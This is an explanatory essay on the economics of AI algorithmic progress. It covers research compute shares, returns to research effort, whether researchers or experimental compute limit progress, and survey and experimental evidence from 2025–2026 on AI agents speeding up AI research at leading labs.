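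These shares also depend on what counts as research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent one-third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Denain and Wu use an estimate that everything other than final training runs cost nine times as much as the final runs, a ratio 27 times as high. The two figures may still be compatible if OpenAI counted large trial runs and unreleased models as training.

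The most detailed measurements come from OLMo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports how many hours each stage of the work used on the institute's chips. Of 8.34 million chip-hours, 6.85 million (82.2%) went to development, which includes searching for good settings, testing mixtures of data, ablations and failed runs.

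| Stage | Share of chip-hours spent on development |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 68.5% |
| Further training on selected data | 97.5% |
| Training on preferred answers | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 91–93% |

Final pre-training runs are large, so they take a fair share of that stage's compute. In the later stages the final run is small, and the team tried many versions before choosing one. An earlier study led by Morrison, from 2025, put development at only about half of the compute for a previous series of models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase in development's share to the extra stages, each with its own choices to test. That can't be the whole explanation, since development now takes well over half of the compute in pre-training alone.

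A high development share shows that making a model takes a lot of trial and error, but it is less clear how much of that work teaches researchers something lasting. A test of two ways to adjust the weights may help with every later model. A search for the best mixture of text for OLMo 3 may not be useful for any other model, and a crashed run may teach researchers nothing. The figures also exclude nearly 4.9 million hours that the team used on a different kind of chip to generate artificial data.

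### Universities and companies

At $2 per chip-hour, the chip time used for OLMo 3 would cost about $17 million, far more than an ordinary university group can spend on one project. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least that much about every twelve hours on training, research and internal use.

The gap between leading AI companies and other developers has grown quickly. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that the computing power used in OpenAI's and Meta's largest announced training runs grew about a million-fold in six years, while the average for notable AI systems grew about 4,000-fold. By 2023, companies were responsible for nearly all of the largest runs. They can also add staff much faster than university departments, which cannot match a laboratory that grows 2.5× a year, or more than 15-fold in three years.

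Cottier and colleagues also looked at the inventions behind the ten largest publicly documented language models. Google, OpenAI and Meta together produced most of these inventions. Google's, including the Transformer, were the most widely used, and OpenAI's were used about a third as much. This might mean that large budgets lead to better ideas, but Google also employed many researchers, and companies may be quicker to adopt methods their own staff know well.

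The compute gap between universities and companies may not matter much for ideas that researchers can test with little compute, such as the Transformer. It matters more for improvements that appear only at large scale. A university group may invent such a method, find that it doesn't help in a small network, and drop it. Companies would then get the credit for good ideas partly because only they had enough compute to see that the ideas worked.

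The same study also gives reason to doubt that more people and papers mean more progress. Between 2010 and 2023, Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth among companies by number of AI publications, but other researchers cited them far less, per author, than Google or Microsoft. DeepMind had 47 citations per author and Microsoft 26. Citations are a poor measure of progress too, since researchers may cite famous laboratories more readily, and much Chinese research appears outside the journals and conferences the study covered. Even so, the number of papers would have been a very misleading guide to who was producing the methods behind large language models.

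### Why steady progress needs more and more researchers

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb asked in 2020 whether ideas are getting harder to find. Their best-known example is Moore's law. Sustaining it took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed only about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate it describes. The economists found the same pattern in other fields, including agriculture.

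One explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. Another is that newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. But the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. A doubling in 2010 added vastly more transistors to a chip than a doubling in 1971, so researchers became far more productive if progress is measured by the number of transistors added. Percentages suit AI better, because a method that halves the compute needed is equally useful whether the earlier requirement was large or small.

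Jones had put the idea into a model of economic growth in 1995. Applied to AI, with A for training efficiency and L for the number of researchers, and leaving out a constant, it becomes

Growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep efficiency growing at the same rate forever. If β is positive, the growth rate falls unless L keeps rising.

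If λ and β are both 1 and efficiency triples, the denominator A^β also triples, so the number of researchers has to triple to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. In general, growth stays steady when L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. The ratio λ/β is called the return to research. For AI, L stands for research effort instead of the number of researchers.

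For Moore's law, the return was about 5. The number of researchers grew eighteenfold in roughly four decades, which is a little over four doublings, or about one per decade, while chip density doubled five times per decade. Ideas got harder to find, but slowly enough that one doubling of researchers supported five doublings of density.

### The return to research in AI

Cunningham and colleagues assume that training efficiency, staff and experimental compute have all grown about 3× a year. Because staff and compute grow at the same rate, research effort also grows 3×, whatever share of the budget each one takes. For growth this fast, they divide logarithms instead of percentages, which is the same as comparing doublings:

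ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

With a return of 1, efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. But the growth rate of efficiency is uncertain, as the earlier sections showed. Ho's best guess of 10× a year gives a return of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues take a rate of 1.5× a year for small training runs from the work of Gundlach's team, which gives a return of about 0.37.

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026. If each dollar bought 49% more computation, the amount of computation rose about 7.4-fold. With a weight of two-thirds on compute and one-third on staff, which grew 3×, research effort would have grown about 5.5×. This figure covers one company in an unusual year and includes final training runs, but it suggests that 3× may be too low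 an estimate of the growth in effort in recent years. The table shows the return for several combinations.

| Growth of efficiency per year | Effort grows 2× | Effort grows 3× | Effort grows 5× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5× | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The highest return is 13 times the lowest. Which row is right depends partly on what we count as a result of research. If a method becomes more valuable only because training runs grow, crediting the whole gain to research effort overstates the return. This favours the 1.5× row, but that row covers only pre-training, and companies have put much of their recent effort into post-training and data.

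Suppose a company doubles its research effort once and keeps it there. With a return of 0.37, its training efficiency eventually ends up about 29% higher than it would otherwise have been. With a return of 1 it is twice as high, and with a return of 2.1 it is more than four times as high. Doubling training compute doubles effective compute by definition, so doubling research effort eventually adds less to effective compute than doubling the final training run if the return is below 1, and more if it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of 1, at which the two add the same amount, but the evidence is too weak to show whether the true return is higher or lower.

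The calculation also assumes that effort caused the gains in efficiency. Dividing the growth of one steadily rising quantity by the growth of another always gives a number, even if neither affects the other. Laboratories learn from each other, so part of a company's improvement comes from research that others paid for. The formula also requires steady growth, which is doubtful for companies whose budgets can grow fivefold in a year.

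If research effort grew 1.5× a year instead of 3×, for example because money or chips ran short, the model predicts that efficiency would eventually double only 37% as often, whatever the value of the disputed return. Efficiency growth of 10× a year would fall to about 2.3×, growth of 3× to 1.5×, and growth of 1.5× to about 1.16×.

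## Whether researchers or experiments limit progress

A single measure of research effort that combines researchers and experimental compute hides a disagreement about which of the two is scarce. Some people think small runs are enough to identify good ideas, so progress depends mainly on having researchers who can come up with them. Others think small runs are weak evidence, and that progress depends on having enough compute to test ideas at close to the size of a full model.

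### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever has emphasized experiments at one time and new ideas at another. In 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. In November 2025, when he was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the episode *Ilya Sutskever* that the field was returning to an age of research. He dated the last one from 2012 to 2020, when people tried one thing after another to see whether anything interesting happened. He said scaling laws and GPT-3 then showed companies that they could get a better model by putting more data and compute into a bigger network, which was a much safer investment than telling researchers to come up with something. Because everyone took this approach, he said, there were now more companies than ideas. He also expected pre-training to run out of text, and he did not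 believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

Sutskever thought compute had been the bottleneck in the 1990s, when people with good ideas could only give small demonstrations that convinced nobody. He doubted that it still was, because proving an idea takes far less compute than building the best possible system. AlexNet needed two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he estimated were together equivalent to about two of today's.

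Patel pointed out that the Transformer did not become famous immediately, and that people adopted it as they saw it work at larger and larger sizes. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI would recognise the next Transformer among 50 ideas without the compute of its rivals. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion and that other companies have less left for research than their budgets suggest, because they serve customers and divide their research among many products. Patel answered that OpenAI alone was reportedly spending $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments.

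Sutskever's company has less compute than its competitors, so he has an interest in believing that research doesn't need the most compute. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Since then, the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster than before, which is surprising if scaling existing methods could bring little more improvement. But new ideas could also have caused the faster fall.

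### What OpenAI did before training GPT-4.5

The best-known testimony for the view that experiments limit progress comes from Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pre-training. He said that many changes look good in small tests and fail in large ones. According to an article by the Japanese company Timewell, OpenAI began large trial runs about a year before the real one. It started from GPT-4's design, which it knew to be stable, and added new elements one at a time to check that each still helped as the scale grew. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* transcribes a team member's recollection of "a number of very large de-risking runs". The results still surprised the team. *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's summary of the same discussion, includes a comment that one of the bigger surprises was how differently the various parts of the work scaled.

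A former OpenAI employee, in an account that Willison quoted, wrote that most ideas start as small experiments and go into a bigger run if the results look promising. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, each with 1/100,000 of the compute used to train its next model, and 30 of them do well enough for a second test with 1/100 of that compute. The first round uses 1% of the next model's training compute and the second uses 30%. With a fifth as much compute for experiments, the laboratory could still run every small test but only five of the larger ones.

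This arrangement is compatible with most of what Sutskever and Paino said. Finding a candidate idea takes little compute, as it did for the Transformer, while finding out which candidates are worth using in an expensive model takes nearly all of it. How much a chip shortage slows progress then depends on how often the small tests are wrong.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes how experimental compute seems to have constrained OpenAI's plans. OpenAI had found that it could improve its models quickly through post-training. Doing this with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too many expensive experiments, so OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5.

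Compute may no longer be the main limit on the final training run. In the discussion of GPT-4.5 that Lockwood transcribed, a team member said that compute had held OpenAI back up to GPT-4, but that data had since become the limit for some parts of the work. A participant also predicted that researchers would now accumulate many small improvements in how much a model learns from a given amount of text, "10% here, 20% there". If 25 improvements of 10% compounded, the total gain would be more than tenfold. Finding them would take many ideas, and experiments precise enough to detect a 10% improvement.

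### Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured how much compute went into developing methods later used in real models. He listed 36 innovations in the pre-training of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

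| Innovation | Purpose | Total FLOP | Chip speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | network design | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | keeps numbers in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | spreads training over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | speeds up part of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

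Some inventions need many chips for only a short time, so they can require high combined chip speed but little total FLOP. A method like ZeRO leaves the result of the calculation unchanged, so its developers don't need to train a whole model to check the model's quality. But they do need a large cluster to test whether the method saves time or memory. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP.

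For the others, the compute used grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86× to 3.38×), and chip speed grew 2.14× a year (1.44× to 2.76×). Barnett sums this up as a yearly doubling. He cites an estimate that performance per dollar grew only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more on each innovation.

He then asked how many of the innovations people could still have developed with limited compute. About half would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training took (on the order of 10^21 FLOP). About half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform about 1,000 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% of their top speed, eight H100s could repeat all the training in the Transformer paper in about three and a half hours. Sutskever's comparison was a little cautious, since by Barnett's figures 64 of the chips used for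 the Transformer would be slower than one H100.

These numbers leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. If researchers tried twenty ideas for each one that worked, and each idea took similar computing power, the Transformer would have taken 8 × 10^20 FLOP in total, still about as much as training GPT-2. An innovation listed at 10^21 FLOP would have taken 2 × 10^22, or about ten weeks on eight H100s. A team with that hardware could do this only about five times a year, so a limit that leaves half of the innovations possible could still delay most of them.

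Researchers use the compute they have, and many could have managed with less. Barnett therefore describes his figures as a lower bound on the compute people used, but not on what they needed. He expects that researchers with fewer chips would run smaller tests, stop bad ones sooner and look for different kinds of ideas. His catalogue also covers only published methods and excludes post-training. Companies such as OpenAI and Google may have secret methods that took far more compute.

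If the trends continue until 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Small groups could not afford that much compute, although it is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train leading models in 2025.

### Should all innovations count equally?

Barnett's "half" counts the Transformer as one innovation out of 36, equal to a slightly better way of splitting text into tokens. Of the doublings in training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, they attributed 72% to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and another 16% to the correction of Kaplan's advice on model size. The compute used to develop the Transformer falls well below both of Barnett's limits. If we count doublings instead of innovations, people could have found considerably more than half of the gains with little compute.

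It is less clear whether the correction required large experiments. Hoffmann's experiments took far more compute than training GPT-2, but Pearce and Song later got nearly the same rule from five tiny models. Pearce and Song already knew the answer they were checking, so their result doesn't prove that a small group would have found the rule first.

Weighting by gains is also problematic, since the Transformer's advantage was so large only because people trained enormous Transformers. In tiny networks it was about sixfold. Methods like ZeRO, which required the equivalent of 50 H100s to test, made the enormous networks practical, but they get hardly any credit when gains are measured by training efficiency. Under a strict hardware limit, researchers would probably still have found the Transformer, but they would have gained much less from it.

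The 36 innovations are not enough to establish how much computing power the next important one will need. The Transformer accounts for so much of the gain that the weighted result is close to a single observation. If it had needed a thousand H100s, the weighted share of discoveries that needed little computing power would have been small, even with the other 35 innovations unchanged.

### Two estimates from the same companies

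Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence in how companies spend their money. When chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company should shift strongly towards chips if it can easily replace one with the other, but hardly change its mix if it needs them in fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this as the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 0, extra staff are useless without extra compute.

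The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and give 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, pay from financial statements or job advertisements, and the price of compute from rental rates for chips. They then fitted the formula

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is staff, w is pay and r is the price of compute. Each company had its own constant. The fit gave σ = 2.58, which makes staff and compute strong substitutes.

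A second version replaces the raw amount of compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Each such experiment needs more compute as models grow. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which staff and compute would be perfect complements.

The same records can support both results, as a hypothetical company illustrates. At first it spends $100 million on staff and $100 million on ten experiments, each the size of its largest model. Some years later, pay has doubled, the price of compute has fallen to a quarter of what it was, and the largest model takes 100 times as much compute. The company has the same number of staff and still runs ten full-size experiments, which now cost $2.5 billion.

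| | Measured in FLOP | Measured in full-size experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay relative to the price of compute | rose 8× | fell 12.5× |
| Compute per employee | rose 100× | unchanged |
| Implied σ | 2.2 | 0 |

If compute is measured in FLOP, the company took advantage of cheap compute by using far more of it per employee. But if it is measured in experiments, the company kept the same ratio of experiments to employees even though experiments had become much more expensive, as if it had no alternative. Its accounts can't show which description is right, because that depends on whether its researchers could have learned as much from smaller experiments.

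The second result is also weakened by a lack of data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute at every company. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company and year, so a formula that relies on changes in the proportions of two inputs will find little, whatever the companies really did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed a lot. They also point out that if the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the formula should not have changed the answer.

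Barnett's catalogue suggests a position in between. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4 to 5× a year, while the compute used in experiments behind published innovations has grown about 2.5×. If the largest runs grew 4.5× a year, experimental compute doubled about 62% as often as the compute for those runs. The first version of Whitfill and Wu's formula effectively assumes 0%, and the second 100%. Barnett's confidence interval implies a range of 41 to 81%, though this excludes the large confirming tests at companies, which would raise the figure.

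### What a fivefold cut in compute would do

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, offers a rule of thumb for smaller changes. He expects that with the same researchers and a fifth of the compute, better methods would arrive about half as fast. The formula behind this is

Speed of progress = K^0.5 × H^0.5

The exponents are judgements rather than measurements. With an exponent of 0.5 for K, cutting K to a fifth while H stays the same reduces speed to 0.2^0.5 = 0.45 of its former value, so progress is about 2.2 times slower. With an exponent of 0.43 for compute, which Greenblatt derived from a survey of forecasters' opinions, progress is almost exactly 2 times slower.

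A formula of this kind has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two results. The table compares this value with others. It gives staff and compute equal weight at the start and leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find.

| σ | With a fifth of the compute | With 100 times the staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 1.8 times slower | 35 times faster |
| 1 | 2.2 times slower | 10 times faster |
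| 0.5 | 3 times slower | 2 times faster |
| 0 | 5 times slower | no faster |

People who disagree strongly about σ may therefore predict similar effects from a moderate shortage of chips. Even if staff and compute are good substitutes, losing most of the compute slows research considerably. The disagreement matters much more for predicting the effect of a huge increase in staff with no new chips. No company has experienced a comparable increase, so past spending is a poor guide to what would happen.

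### Do the best improvements need large experiments?

Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab tried to classify improvements by how much compute they need. In a 2025 guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson distinguished improvements that help small models from "compute-dependent" ones, which have little effect or even hurt performance until training uses a lot of compute. The team based the classification mainly on published descriptions of successive models. If a method appeared only in the largest models, they took that as a sign that it was compute-dependent.

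They also tested several methods on a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million weights. Three that they considered independent of compute (layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention) together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5×. For compute-dependent methods such as the Transformer, they cited gains of 10 to 50× or more at large scale. Josephson guessed that such methods account for perhaps 99% of the total gain over the years, and concluded that the biggest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

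Josephson gave DeepSeek as an example of a company that got by with limited hardware. The final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. But he thought that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale, so the case doesn't show that a company could have found them on small machines.

Greenblatt objected that the study confused whether an improvement helps more at large scale with whether researchers need large experiments to find it. The three largest advances the study discusses are the Transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and multi-query attention. According to Greenblatt, researchers first developed all three with around 10^19 FLOP or less, about seven orders of magnitude below today's largest runs. Barnett's figure for the Transformer is four times higher, but that hardly affects the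 argument.

Multi-query attention was also the only method in the experiments that the team had classified as compute-dependent. When a Transformer generates text, it stores numbers about every earlier token, with a separate set for each of its many "attention heads", which capture different relationships between tokens. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set, which saves memory when the model is running. The team found that it did not lower the loss in training, but Greenblatt pointed out that it was not meant to.

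Researchers can calculate this memory saving without a large model. If a model has 80 layers with 64 heads each, and each head stores 256 two-byte numbers per token, it needs 2.6 megabytes per token, or 26 gigabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens. If the heads in each layer share one set of numbers, the total falls to 0.4 gigabytes. But researchers do need an experiment to find out how much this change harms the quality of a large model's answers.

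Greenblatt seems right about where these ideas came from, and the study's own experiments provide little evidence about compute-dependence. But he conceded that the three examples are unusual. Large, simple advances are easier to notice, so people are more likely to find them early and in small networks. He thought it plausible that the secret methods companies use today are harder to predict from small runs.

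Josephson argued that "small" has changed meaning. Researchers at a leading company may call a test on dozens or hundreds of H100s small because it is tiny compared with a final run. In one day, a hundred H100s at 40% of their top speed perform about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, more than GPT-2's training run. So even when company researchers report that small experiments are enough, a university group may not be able to run them.

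### How small experiments can predict large models

A single small run shows only whether a change helps at that size. To estimate how the benefit varies with size, researchers can train models with the old and new methods at several sizes, fit a scaling law to each set of results, and compare the fitted lines at the size they care about. If each run uses three times as much compute as the one before, the whole series uses only about 1.5 times as much as its largest run. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

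Comparing training methods requires careful measurement. By Kaplan's formula, a method that saves 10% of training compute lowers the loss by only about 0.5%. Two runs of the same method can end with slightly different losses because they start from different random weights, so a team may have to repeat each run several times to detect the improvement.

Badly chosen settings can cause larger errors. In an ordinary Transformer, the best learning rate gets smaller as the network gets wider. Each output is a sum over many weights, so changing every weight slightly in the same direction changes the output more in a wide network. With 4,096 inputs instead of 256, the output can change 16 times as much. A learning rate that was ideal in a small test may therefore ruin a large run, and researchers may wrongly blame the new method they are testing.

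In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues published maximal update parametrisation (muP), which lets researchers find the best learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. It changes the starting weights and gives some layers a learning rate inversely proportional to their width, so that one step of training changes their outputs by about the same amount whatever the network's width. Yang's team tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The large model beat OpenAI's published results for that size, and the tuning used only 7% as much compute as training it. But researchers can't use muP to tell whether a new design that does better in small networks will also do better in large ones.

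Public contests make small experiments more reliable by fixing the task. Keller Jordan started one in 2024 in which entrants compete to train a network fastest, on eight H100s, to a set loss that matches the smallest version of GPT-2. The starting program, by Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes. By January 2025 the record was just under three minutes, and entrants have lowered it since. Karpathy's nanochat has a similar contest for the full-sized GPT-2, in which a run of about three hours in January 2026 cost the $73 mentioned earlier. When a run takes three minutes, a person can test a change many times in an afternoon, and others can check the result.

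The optimiser Muon came out of Jordan's contest, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI later used it to train a model with a trillion weights. This is good evidence that cheap experiments can produce methods that work at very large scale. But Moonshot had to modify Muon first, because some numbers inside the network grew out of control in larger runs. The contest could not have revealed this problem because its networks are too small to have it.

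### Improvements that small tests get wrong

When an improvement depends on scale, researchers can overestimate or underestimate it. The table shows the compute-equivalent gain of two hypothetical methods. A gain below 1 means the new method needs more compute than the old one.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Method that gets better with scale | Method that gets worse with scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
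| 10^17 | 0.33× | 2.5× |
| 10^18 | 0.5× | 2× |
| 10^19 | 0.75× | 1.6× |
| 10^22 | 2.5× | 0.8× |
| 10^26 | 13× | 0.3× |

A laboratory that tests both methods at 10^18 FLOP will keep the wrong one. The method it keeps is the kind Paino described, which gets worse with scale, and the laboratory will discover this in a larger, more expensive trial. It may never discover that it was wrong to reject the other method, because a method that fails the small test doesn't get a large one. People inside companies are therefore likely to report many ideas that failed at scale and few that were wrongly abandoned.

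Greenblatt answers that careful researchers would look at the trend. In tests at 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, the first method improves by half with each tenfold increase in compute, and extending that trend to 10^26 gives the correct answer, 13×. In practice the trend is hard to measure. If the first and last results are each wrong by 15%, in opposite directions, the prediction could be as low as about 4× or as high as about 43×. The trend may also bend somewhere between 10^19 and 10^26. Larger tests shorten the extrapolation, so a company with more compute can predict better as well as test more ideas.

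More compute can also replace some of a researcher's judgement. Forethought points out that a badly built Transformer, only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, would now have an obvious advantage. Training runs were smaller in 2017, so the Transformer's inventors had to build and tune it well enough to show an advantage over methods that people had refined for years. Forethought infers that scale-dependent improvements become easier to find as training runs grow, even if researchers don't become more skilled.

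Some methods have almost no visible effect on a small model. In reinforcement learning, a model has to find some correct solutions by itself before it can learn from them. If a small model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 90% chance of never succeeding in 1,000 attempts. A larger model that succeeds once in 20 attempts will produce about 50 successes in the same number. A researcher who tried the method only on the small model would see no effect and have no trend to extrapolate.

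## AI systems as research staff, 2025 to 2026

For most of the time since 2012, a laboratory could speed up its research by hiring more people or buying more chips for their experiments. From 2025 it could also use chips to do part of the researchers' work by running AI agents, models that write programs, run them and act on the results. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run models that write code for its own use had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have been 1% or less at the start. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the figure, found almost no data on how much any laboratory spends on running models for research.

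Using AI agents as researchers blurs the line between compute and ideas. Suppose a company spends an extra $10 million on chips and runs agents on them, and the agents find a method that halves the compute needed for training. The usual calculation attributes the doubling of effective compute entirely to better methods, because training compute has not changed, even though the company bought only computing power. The result would be the same if the company had spent the $10 million on human researchers who found the same method.

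Agents also create a feedback loop, because better models make better agents, which can help develop the next models. The strength of the loop depends on how much useful work the agents do, and most evidence on that comes from the companies that sell them.

### Writing and speeding up code

Anthropic gives each new model the same task before release. The model gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

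Anthropic warns against reading the 52× result as a gain in real training, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves. The task is more useful for comparing models with each other and with people. It also suits agents unusually well, because they can time the program and see at once whether each change helped.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, argued that the eightfold increase still implies that each researcher's total output more than doubled. For example, if 1% more code raises research output by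 a third of a percent, eight times the code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. Kwa's argument assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before 2025, which is doubtful when long programs take almost no effort to write. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a wider survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that people thought AI made them about 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. This may be because people use AI for many tasks that weren't worth doing when they took longer.

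Experiments have found much smaller effects than surveys. In early 2025 METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on a task when they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the original study took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the gains could be much larger among the people and tasks missing from the experiment. A programmer who relies on agents may refuse to take part if that means doing some tasks without them.

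### Doing whole research projects

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project, carried out almost entirely by AI agents, on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute, roughly what two researchers would cost for a week at $470,000 a year each. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the way to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

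In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research on new models Claude does. It divided the research into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far Claude had automated each one. By this measure, Claude "led" under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and, as Tadepalli notes, published neither the list of tasks nor the rating for each. Weighting by staff time can also mislead, because choosing which large experiment to fund may take only an afternoon but matter more than a month of programming.

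In the same month OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that the agents had still needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

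Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on less well-defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

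Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and the authors may have been demanding judges of work on their own questions. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's project is informative, because Anthropic's agents had a score to maximise and could tell which of their ideas were working, while the agents in Kirgis's study also had to decide what would count as a good answer.

### Has progress sped up?

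Agents could do a large share of the work without making models improve faster. Anthropic therefore tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. In April 2026 it estimated that growth in their scores had risen 1.86-fold if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. In September Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

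Two months later METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. An estimate without the latest internal models had been about 1.7 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), points out that if only released models are counted, a single jump with Mythos Preview could explain the scores.

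METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and by October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed much of the reasoning before publication, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much. More experiments may also have contributed, since Anthropic was spending much more on research compute than a year earlier. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University had already complained in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated research depends almost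 entirely on what companies choose to release.

METR also reported that staff using Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This 12-fold gain for individuals came with only a twofold gain in pace, and people disagree about how closely the two are connected. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly a 40-fold gain in individual productivity, about ten times what it saw with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers work about 5 times as fast would be enough.

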